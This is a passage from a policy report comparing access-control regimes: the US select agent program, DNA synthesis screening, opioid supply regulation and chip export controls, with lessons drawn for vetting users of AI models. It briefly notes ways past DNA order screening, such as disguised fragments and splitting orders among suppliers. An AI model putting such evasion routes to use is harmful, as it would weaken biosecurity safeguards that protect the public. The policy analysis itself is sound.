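Plague is also a Tier 1 agent, meaning it is among those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or similar disasters. About half of the registered institutions hold at least one Tier 1 agent. For these agents, the university must do its own review of each person's suitability before granting access, and must keep watching for problems afterwards. The institution decides most of the details, and might call references or former employers. Staff also need a way to report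 worrying behavior by a colleague, or a difficulty of their own that might make their work unsafe. The FBI's check can find a conviction, but colleagues are more likely than the FBI to notice that somebody has started making threats.

The certificate covers only the work described in the application. According to its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that year, about four per institution. More than half changed the description of existing work. A few kinds of experiment need separate approval, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors might use against it. The program received two such requests in 2024 and approved both.

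A laboratory also needs approval before each transfer of an agent, and the recipient must be registered. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024. This control works only if the sender knows what is in the package. For years, the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The Army laboratory that sent it believed radiation had killed the spores, so it saw no need to treat them as a select agent.

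### The figures for 2024

The program's latest annual report, which CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* dates to September 2025, covers 2024.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at year's end | 230 |
| People with approved access at year's end | 8,902 |
| Access approvals during the year, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
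| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Security matters passed to the FBI | 14 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |

None of the 273 releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory. A release here usually means that a worker may have been exposed, for example through a needle stick or a bite from an infected animal.

The nine losses account for most of the 14 matters that went to the FBI. One institution found its missing material, and the program attributes the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. The remaining matters included a trespasser and a suspected phishing email. Inventories are a weak defense against theft of a living agent anyway, because someone could take a few cells and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials.

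The lack of suspensions is hard to interpret because the program prefers to have an institution with serious problems write a voluntary corrective plan. Two institutions were following such plans in 2024. The program also referred an institution to investigators for breaking the rules on inventories and records, which could have led to a penalty. Most laboratories may well be careful, but a regulator that relies on cooperation would report few suspensions even if some were not.

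For 2025, the program has published figures only on how quickly it sends inspection reports. It sent 88 percent of its 164 final reports within its target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). A 43-day lapse in government funding caused all but one of the delays.

### Why so few people fail

In 2024 the FBI's check found 18 disqualified people, compared with 4,210 approvals, so roughly one application in 235 was refused. The number of disqualified people has stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. The law also bars people with suspected links to terrorism, but none of the 18 was refused for that reason.

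Deterrence could explain the low number. A scientist with a criminal record knows the FBI will look for it, and a university has little reason to nominate someone who will fail. The check may therefore keep out many people who never appear in the statistics.

But the number would also be low if the check deterred nobody, because most microbiologists have no serious convictions and the FBI checks a database for a short list of facts. A scientist with a clean record who planned an attack would pass. The program could learn more by asking institutions, in confidence, how many candidates withdrew once they heard about the check. Their answers would give some idea of deterrence, but not of how many dangerous people had passed.

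The refusals seem legally correct. Four of the 18 people appealed, and none won. But a legally correct refusal can still keep out someone harmless, such as a researcher with an old fraud conviction.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army research institute in Maryland. Ivins had a security clearance and was one of the government's experts on anthrax. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

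The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence that spores in the letters shared several rare mutations with those in a flask of anthrax that Ivins kept. Investigators also pointed to his unusual late-night hours in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. But more than 100 people had access to the flask or to samples from it, and the FBI had to rule out the others by ordinary detective work. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made so much dried anthrax without anyone noticing.

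A National Research Council committee, which reviewed the science at the FBI's request, reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It found the genetic results consistent with the flask but thought the FBI had overstated their strength. In 2014 GAO also criticized the statistical basis of the genetic tests. Neither review cleared Ivins. The committee accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain, which is common in laboratories and rare in nature, so the spores probably came from a laboratory regardless of who mailed them.

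If the FBI was right, the case shows how little a records check can do to stop an insider. The present check didn't exist in 2001, but Ivins would probably have passed it, since he had no criminal record and no court had committed him to a mental hospital. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later studied his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. The Army could have obtained this information before the attacks but did not seek it.

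The government added the Tier 1 suitability review in 2012 to address this weakness. The review is more likely than the FBI's check to catch someone whose behavior changes after approval, but it depends on colleagues who may be reluctant to report a friend and on scientists who may avoid seeking treatment if they fear losing their jobs.

### Agents outside registered laboratories

Through registration, the government learns a lot about the laboratories in the program, but hospitals and veterinary laboratories outside it also find select agents in samples from sick people and animals. Unregistered laboratories sent the program about 360 reports of such finds in 2024, judging by the percentages in its annual report. They had done nothing wrong, but they had to destroy the agent, transfer it to a registered laboratory or register themselves.

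Staff at unregistered laboratories face more danger than staff at registered ones because they often don't know what they are handling. A technician may open a culture on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a dangerous bacterium. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after possible exposures in 2024, 876 worked at unregistered institutions.

Old collections are another gap. In 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world may keep that virus, and neither is on that campus.

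Vetting misses people who never apply. In 2022, a local code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labeled with the names of pathogens. Federal officials reported no sign of select agents, but they relied on the labels and did not test the samples. Homeland Security Newswire complains that such discoveries depend on luck, and this one seems to have.

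### What the rules cost researchers

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the burden on science by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes disease but isn't a select agent.

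The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and more institutions worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few approved institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to. But authors left the field faster than before, a change they didn't see among *Klebsiella* researchers. Each paper on a select agent also required about two to five times as much research money as before.

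The rules probably caused only part of that increase. The anthrax letters also led the government to spend far more on biodefense, and some of that money went to new buildings, training for newcomers and vaccine development, which produce few papers at first. The comparison with *Klebsiella* research can't correct for this, because that field had no similar surge in funding. The study is good evidence that research continued under strict controls, but much weaker evidence of what the controls cost.

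Some applicants also wait a long time. Two applications from 2019 were still open at the start of 2024, and that year officials approved one and the other applicant withdrew. Some of the delay may come from applicants still finishing their buildings or correcting problems. The number of registered institutions fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and approved transfers fell by half. The three institutions that left in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents, but the figures don't show whether the rules had made the work less attractive.

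### Ordering the DNA instead

The program controls stocks of dangerous organisms, so it works best when an attacker has to get the organism from someone who already has it. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook University showed that this was no longer always necessary by building infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail. The method takes considerable skill, especially for larger viruses, but it doesn't require a sample from a registered laboratory.

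The select agent rules cover some genetic material. Complete genetic material from certain viruses can start an infection by itself, so the program treats it like the virus. A short piece of DNA usually can't infect anything, and anyone can order one, so the companies that make DNA have become gatekeepers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how a company compares an ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and decides whether to fill, delay or reject the order.

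For years this screening was voluntary. Several DNA makers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent, from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments.

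A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a post by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

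Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up a genetic sequence), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, much as the MIT group did. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

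The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This gives the seller some control over a machine after delivery, whereas Fortra had no such control over old copies of Cobalt Strike.

Penalties fall on institutions as well as individuals. A recipient that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their scientists, but it could also hurt colleagues who did nothing wrong.

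The policy's main gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or individuals, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Suppliers with federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that experts interviewed by the journal *Science* also pointed to technical gaps. Kevin Esvelt, who led the MIT group, warned that someone could buy short pieces from several suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that machines already in use aren't covered, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but wasn't sure NIST would get enough money for the work.

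Congress could close the largest gap by covering every American supplier, and members of both parties have introduced bills in the House and Senate. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favor of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA makers signed too, and their support is more telling because the burden would fall mainly on their companies. However, careful companies would also benefit from a rule that binds cheaper competitors. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) suggests clearer authority under the law that supports the select agent program.

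Even then, customers could order from abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier with only local customers would have no such reason to adopt it.

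### What could work for thousands of AI users

The FBI's records check is the part of the select agent program that could most easily cover more people. It already handles thousands of approvals a year, and each involves searching databases for a fixed list of facts. But an AI developer can't search the FBI's files on its own authority, so it would need either a law allowing it to or a commercial check that covers fewer records. Either way, the check would probably find few attackers.

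Responsible officials could also help AI developers control access. The program has about 39 approved people for every registered institution, so the government can deal with one official on many matters instead of dozens of scientists. A developer could ask a hospital or security company to appoint someone who confirms each user's job, ends access for people who leave and reports incidents. Independent researchers have nobody to fill this role, so they would need another way to get access.

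Inspections and advance approval of each project would be much harder to extend. A developer that inspected 10,000 customers at the select agent program's rate would need about 8,500 inspections a year. Suitability reviews would also be hard to extend, because they rely on people who see the applicant at work. These checks make more sense for dozens of institutions with access to the most dangerous capabilities, as in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

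When there are many users, DNA screening is the better precedent. Software checks each order, and people review the suspicious ones. AI developers already filter requests in roughly this way, but they could also copy DNA screening by having an outside body such as NIST test the filters. Filtering is harder for them because a DNA screener can compare an order with known dangerous sequences, while a user can word the same request to a model in countless ways.

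## Letting professionals decide: prescription drugs and the opioid crisis

The select agent program can examine every applicant because fewer than 9,000 people have its approval. No government office could examine every prescription for opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone. American pharmacies filled about 255 million of them in 2012, the peak year. The law therefore leaves the decision on each prescription to a doctor and a pharmacist.

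Opioids relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. In 2017, 47,600 Americans died of overdoses involving an opioid, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Many of them had taken heroin or illegally made fentanyl, but the crisis began with pills that licensed companies made and licensed doctors prescribed.

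### The closed system

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with no accepted medical use. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, the strictest category a doctor can ordinarily prescribe from. The law forbids refills of Schedule II drugs, so patients need a new prescription each time. The rules loosen from Schedule III to Schedule V.

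Everyone who handles these drugs on the way to the patient must register with the DEA, which has about 1.7 million registrants. They may supply the drugs only to one another or to patients with a valid reason to have them. Lawyers call this a closed system of distribution.

Each year the DEA sets a quota for the total amount of oxycodone that manufacturers may produce, after considering an estimate from the Food and Drug Administration, and divides it among them. Manufacturers sell the pills to distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies. Both must report their transactions and any suspicious orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart from a customer's normal pattern. Finally, a doctor writes a prescription and a pharmacist fills it.

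| Link | Main legal duty | What it was paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Stay within its quota and report suspicious orders | Pills sold |
| Distributor | Know its customers and report suspicious orders | Pills delivered |
| Doctor | Prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose | Visits, and in some clinics pills |
| Pharmacy | Refuse prescriptions that it knows lack such a purpose | Prescriptions filled |

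Every link in the supply chain had a duty to stop diversion, but each also earned more when more pills were sold. OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996, shows how far a seller could go to increase sales. Prescriptions for it outside cancer care rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Purdue later received a criminal judgment of $5.5 billion for conduct that included payoffs to doctors, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*.

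The DEA didn't sell drugs, but it had to make sure that patients didn't run short. It raised the oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013. The process was partly circular, because the law requires the agency to consider past sales when it sets quotas, and those sales included pills that ended up with dealers. The DEA's quota rule didn't explicitly list diversion among the factors to consider until 2018.

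In Chain Drug Review's *HDA’s statement on Inspector General’s DEA report*, the distributors' trade group criticizes the DEA over the rising quotas. The criticism is fair, but a quota is only an upper limit, and it never required distributors to fill suspicious orders.

### Where people got the pills

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a staff report on West Virginia, quotes an internal DEA account of how pills were diverted from medical use there. Some doctors prescribed too much because they knew little about pain or addiction. Others sold prescriptions for cash. Some patients collected prescriptions from one doctor after another (doctor shopping). Pills also came from pill mills, clinics, many of them in Florida, that hand out large amounts of controlled drugs without a medical reason. Thieves robbed pharmacies, and patients' friends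 and relatives passed pills on.

The 2018 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large federal survey, gives a rough idea of how common some of these routes were. It asked people who had misused prescription painkillers in the past year how they got the ones they misused most recently.

| Source of the last painkiller misused, 2018 | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Free from a friend or relative | 38.6% |
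| Bought from a friend or relative | 9.5% |
| Taken from a friend or relative without asking | 3.2% |
| Prescribed by one doctor | 34.7% |
| Prescribed by more than one doctor | 2.0% |
| Stolen from a clinic, hospital or pharmacy | 0.9% |
| Bought from a dealer or other stranger | 6.5% |
| Some other way | 4.6% |

Only 2 percent had been doctor shopping. Most of the friends and relatives had probably got their pills lawfully too. In the 2013 survey, more than 80 percent of people who got free pills from a friend or relative said the giver had got them from a single doctor.

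These figures count each person equally, whether he took one of his wife's pills for a backache or ten pills a day. Jones, Paulozzi and Mack (2014), in *Sources of Prescription Opioid Pain Relievers by Frequency of Past-Year Nonmedical Use*, looked separately at people who misused opioids on at least 200 days a year. Doctors were the largest single source for these heaviest users, about 27 percent of whom got their pills by prescription. Another 26 percent got them free from friends or relatives, 23 percent bought them from friends or relatives, and 15 percent bought them from dealers.

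### Warnings in the shipment data

Distributors knew how many pills they delivered, even though they could not see what happened in a doctor's office. Over ten years they shipped 20.8 million opioid pills to pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people. In Kermit, population 406, a single pharmacy received nearly 9 million in two years. These pharmacies also had customers from outside town, but no plausible number of them could explain such quantities.

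Distributors had internal limits, called thresholds, that were supposed to stop this. In 2007 McKesson, one of three distributors that together control about 85 percent of the American drug supply, shipped the Kermit pharmacy an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, 36 times the threshold in its own monitoring program. Cardinal Health, another of the three, raised one Williamson pharmacy's threshold five times in two weeks in June 2008, to 155,000 pills a month. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found no explanation for any of the increases in the company's files. The new threshold had no effect, because the pharmacy's orders stayed below it for almost three years.

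Distributors argued that they only filled orders for prescriptions written by licensed doctors and dispensed by licensed pharmacies. At a hearing, a subcommittee chair replied by asking about their legal duty to "know their customer" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). The distributors had a point about individual prescriptions, since they can't diagnose patients, but they didn't need medical training to question 9,650 pills a day in a town of 406 people.

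The DEA had even better information, because its shipment database, ARCOS, combined the reports of all manufacturers and distributors. It covered every transaction in Schedule I and II drugs and some in Schedule III. The agency could have compared the Kermit pharmacy with its neighbors. Between 2006 and 2012, that pharmacy received more than 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone, which works out to roughly eight times as many per year as the busiest of four Rite Aid pharmacies in the area.

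Before 2010, however, DEA staff mainly used the database to strengthen cases against suspects they had found by other means. Searching it was slow, manual work, and the reports contained errors. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so investigators often waited a year for complete data. Companies had to submit the records, but apparently no rule required the DEA to check them for outliers.

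Reports of suspicious orders were even less useful. The DEA set up a central database for them in 2008, but most companies sent their reports to local offices, which never uploaded them. The database contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. When the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General asked for the reports sent to local offices, the DEA couldn't find them. McKesson reported no suspicious orders from West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, and then reported more than 10,000 in under five years.

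Each distributor also saw only its own sales. If one dropped a pharmacy, another could start supplying it without knowing why the first had stopped. The DEA didn't warn distributors about suspect customers because it considered this unfair to businesses that hadn't been proven guilty.

The agency also became less willing to act quickly. Its strongest tool is the immediate suspension order, which stops a registrant from handling controlled drugs before any hearing. The agency issued 59 of these orders in fiscal year 2011 and only 5 in 2015. Part of the drop came from the end of a special operation in Florida, but even excluding Florida, the average fell from about 26 a year in 2010–2012 to about 8 a year in 2013–2017. DEA lawyers had begun to demand more evidence after criticism from a judge, and they got on badly with the investigators. Prosecutors also often asked the agency to wait while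 they built criminal cases.

The DEA has since fixed much of this. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) recommended that the DEA use algorithms to find unusual patterns, and in 2021 the agency introduced a system that shows regional trends and outliers. GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. DEA training slides describe a central system for suspicious orders, and distributors can look up how much a customer buys from other suppliers. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* explains that a 2018 law requires every registrant to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report them to the DEA. However, DEA guidance still lets each company decide whether to set thresholds and how high.

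### Penalties that came late

Early penalties did little to change distributors' behavior. The DEA took action against the three largest distributors in 2007 and 2008, and two of them paid multimillion-dollar fines, but all three continued to ship large volumes of opioids to West Virginia.

Later settlements were much bigger. In 2022 the same three distributors agreed to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. Pharmacy chains settled as well. In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay another $315 million to end a federal lawsuit accusing it of supplying opioids for profit at the expense of public safety (PBS News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). The grocery chain Albertsons reached a $773 million settlement with a group of states that month, but it was not yet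 final when Davidson described it in *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons* (2026).

Purdue closed on May 1, 2026, when a $7.4 billion settlement with the company and its owners, the Sackler family, took effect. In 2024, the Supreme Court had rejected parts of an earlier deal. The Sacklers paid about $1.5 billion on May 1 and owe three more installments by May 2029, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). A nonprofit foundation owns Knoa Pharma, the new company that makes Purdue's drugs. A court order bars Knoa from marketing opioids and from basing pay on opioid sales, as the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma* explains.

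The order on pay is particularly sensible because it changes what employees gain from each extra sale. The money will help pay for treatment, but it arrives many years after the sales, and most of the managers who approved them have probably moved on. Losing a registration is a more immediate threat to a distributor. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the DEA's decision to revoke Masters Pharmaceutical's registration, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA’s manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*. In 2023 the agency decided it could no longer trust Morris & Dickson, which had failed to report thousands of unusually large orders (Federal Register, 2023), but the distributor kept its registration under a settlement the next year.

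### Making doctors check the record

States run databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, called prescription drug monitoring programs. A doctor can use one to see whether someone else has recently prescribed a patient opioids. Few doctors checked the databases at first, so some states began to require it.

*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) tested whether requiring checks of a state's prescription database affected opioid use. It used prescription records from 2007 to 2013 for people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans. It compared changes in opioid use in states that introduced a database or a duty to check it with changes over the same period in states that did not.

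Databases had no measurable effect where doctors could ignore them. Where doctors had to check them, the share of opioid patients who got prescriptions from five or more prescribers fell by 8 percent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent. The effects were stronger in states that required a check in most cases than in states that required one only when the doctor was suspicious.

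This is good evidence that a duty to check data matters more than having the data, but weaker evidence about the opioid crisis as a whole. Medicare patients are older or sicker than most people who misuse opioids, and Medicare's records don't include pills bought for cash. The reductions also concern doctor shopping, which the national survey suggests was a minor source of misused opioids. A database can't do much to stop a patient with one doctor and one lawful prescription from sharing pills with a relative.

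### Closing Florida's pill mills

In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices were in Florida. That year the state began requiring pain clinics to register. In 2011 it banned most doctors from dispensing the strongest opioids themselves, and police and the DEA raided clinics. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General credits two DEA operations with 118 arrests, the closure of at least 40 clinics and the surrender of more than 80 registrations.

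Florida's death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by 52 percent between 2010 and 2012, according to Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues (2014) in *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes*. Heroin deaths roughly doubled but were still few, so total overdose deaths fell by about 17 percent.

That comparison can't separate the effect of the crackdown from the effects of national changes, such as a new version of OxyContin that arrived in August 2010. *Opioid Overdose Deaths and Florida's Crackdown on Pill Mills* (Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues, 2016) therefore used North Carolina as a control. It estimated that Florida had about 1,000 fewer deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months than it would have had without the crackdown. One comparison state isn't enough to support a precise number, but it seems clear that the crackdown reduced these deaths.

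Florida's crackdown succeeded within the state but may have done harm elsewhere. Many of the pills had gone to buyers from Appalachia, and if those buyers turned to heroin and died, their deaths would have been counted in West Virginia or Kentucky, not Florida. The crackdown was still well targeted, because the businesses it closed had few legitimate patients.

### The new OxyContin

The original OxyContin released its oxycodone over about 12 hours, but people could crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that is hard to crush and turns to gel when wet. Patients who swallowed it as directed could continue as before.

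After OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, misuse of it fell, but many users switched to heroin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states and found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been highest before 2010. The rise began soon after the reformulation, as expected if the new pill caused the switch. Misuse of other painkillers did not predict the same rise, which makes it less likely that generally worse drug problems in those states explain the result. Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the reformulation.

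Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the months when trends in opioid consumption and heroin deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They conclude that each death the reformulated pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so total opioid deaths did not fall.

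The two studies use different methods and largely agree, so the switch is hard to dismiss as coincidence. The exact share is less certain, because Florida's crackdown came within months of the new pill and Mexican traffickers were expanding their heroin sales at the time. Neither study shows that the new pill was a mistake in the long run, because it may have kept some people from starting to misuse OxyContin. But those benefits would come slowly, while people already addicted needed another source within days.

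### Patients who lost their medicine

The government tightened supply most sharply after much of the demand had moved to heroin and fentanyl. The DEA cut the oxycodone quota by 27 percent in 2017, and opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 percent between January 2017 and August 2019, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). Many of the eliminated prescriptions were presumably unnecessary, but some belonged to patients who had taken opioids for years and depended on them.

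In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to avoid raising opioid doses to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day or more, or to carefully justify doing so. The advice was voluntary and applied only to dose increases, but insurers, pharmacies and lawmakers often treated 90 milligrams as a limit for everyone. Some doctors cut patients' doses quickly or stopped prescribing opioids.

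Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021) studied what happened to such patients in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids*. They followed about 114,000 people who had been on stable, high doses for at least a year. After a dose reduction, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 people per year, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses were not reduced. Mental health crises were about twice as common. Doctors may have cut doses for the patients who already worried them most, which would exaggerate the difference. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for known risks but couldn't adjust for everything a doctor notices.

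Other patients couldn't find a doctor. For *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues (2019) posed as patients who already took opioids for pain and called 194 Michigan clinics. Staff at 41 percent of the clinics said their doctors would not prescribe opioids to the caller. These clinics refused a whole type of patient, much as banks close some accounts because of the customer's line of work.

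In 2022 the CDC revised its guidance, removing the specific dose limits from its main recommendations. It also warned against turning the recommendations into rigid rules and advised doctors not to stop opioids abruptly unless the patient was in immediate danger. The revision was welcome, but it came six years after the original advice and did not automatically change the state laws and insurance policies based on that advice.

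### Which lessons carry over to AI

**A gatekeeper paid by volume** is a concern for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic earn more when the customers they approve use their models more. The incentive is probably weaker than a pill mill's, because most of their revenue comes from ordinary use and a serious attack could cost them far more than one customer pays. A developer that runs its own service also can't blame a distributor or a doctor. That changes when it sells through cloud companies and resellers, because each company could assume that another has checked the customer.

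Developers could adopt something like Knoa's rule on pay, so that the people who approve applications have no sales targets. They could also require anyone who raises a customer's usage limit to record the reason. A similar requirement would at least have made Cardinal's five unexplained increases harder to approve.

The problem that carries over most directly to AI is that nobody has to use the monitoring data. To avoid the DEA's mistake with ARCOS, a developer could follow the states that made doctors check prescription records, and require a reviewer to read an account's flagged requests before renewing the account or moving it to a higher tier. The rule should cover every renewal, because Buchmueller and Carey found smaller effects where doctors had to check only when suspicious. Developers can examine a request before answering it, whereas the DEA often had to wait a year. But a reviewer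 may find five odd questions about malware harder to interpret than a doctor would find five prescriptions from five prescribers.

It is less clear that lawful access will be the main source of AI misuse. A cousin can take a patient's spare pills without the doctor or manufacturer knowing, whereas an AI developer may notice a second user on a hosted account. However, a model's answers are easier to pass on than pills, because the person who shares them still has them. Motives also differ, since most people who gave away a painkiller probably thought they were helping, while a security professional would have more reason to be wary of a friend who wanted a working exploit.

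Nobody seems to have a breakdown for AI like the one in the drug survey. Developers could start one by recording whether the account in each confirmed case of misuse was unvetted, approved, shared or stolen. If most cases came from approved users acting alone, stricter login rules would do little to prevent misuse.

The risk that **late tightening moves demand to something worse** applies only partly to AI models. People addicted to OxyContin would become ill within a day or so without an opioid, and heroin was cheap and strong. An attacker who loses access to a restricted model has no such physical need, and might give up or settle for an open-weight model. If that model is much less capable, the restriction has still reduced the danger. If it is nearly as capable, the main effect is that the developer can no longer monitor the attacker.

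The timing of restrictions still matters, because honest users come to depend on a tool too. A hospital that has built its security work around a restricted model could be left exposed if the developer suddenly withdrew it. A developer could avoid most of this risk by setting strict limits at launch and relaxing them as it learns more, roughly as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. If it has to tighten them later, it could cut off clear abusers at once, as Florida did with its pill mills, and give everyone else time to move their work.

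## Licensing by destination and end use: export controls

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic's customers had no time to move their work. The department used export control law, which Congress and federal officials developed mainly for goods and technical knowledge that leave the country.

### A license decision, step by step

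Suppose an American company wants to sell 2,000 H200s, which are advanced Nvidia AI chips, to a data center in Malaysia. The data center's owner is headquartered in the United States and plans to rent 800 of the chips to a firm headquartered in Beijing. The seller has to answer five questions before it ships the chips.

| Question | Answer for this sale |
|---|---|
| Is the item covered? | Yes, the H200 is on the Commerce Control List. |
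| Where is it going? | Malaysia, which normally requires a license for such chips. American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller sends monthly reports. |
| Who receives it? | An American-owned data center and, through it, a Chinese firm. |
| For what use? | Remote computing for the Chinese firm, above the permitted amount. |
| Does an exception apply? | No, so the seller needs a license. |

The Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology mostly by what they can do. Most everyday products aren't on it, and companies can usually export them without a license unless the buyer or the use is forbidden. BIS, the Commerce Department office that issues the licenses, measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with how many bits it uses for each number.

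In this example, whether a license is required depends on the use. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, the limit for Chinese customers of a foreign data center is 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review, so 758 of them exceed the limit, and the Beijing firm's 800 come to about 12.7 million. If the firm rented 750, this rule would not require a license. The data center could not avoid the limit by dividing the firm's work between two linked sites, because BIS counts them together.

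WilmerHale points out that American ownership exempts the buyer from the Malaysian requirement but not from the limit on Chinese customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is also necessary when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The main exclusion is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as an online shop's suggestions.

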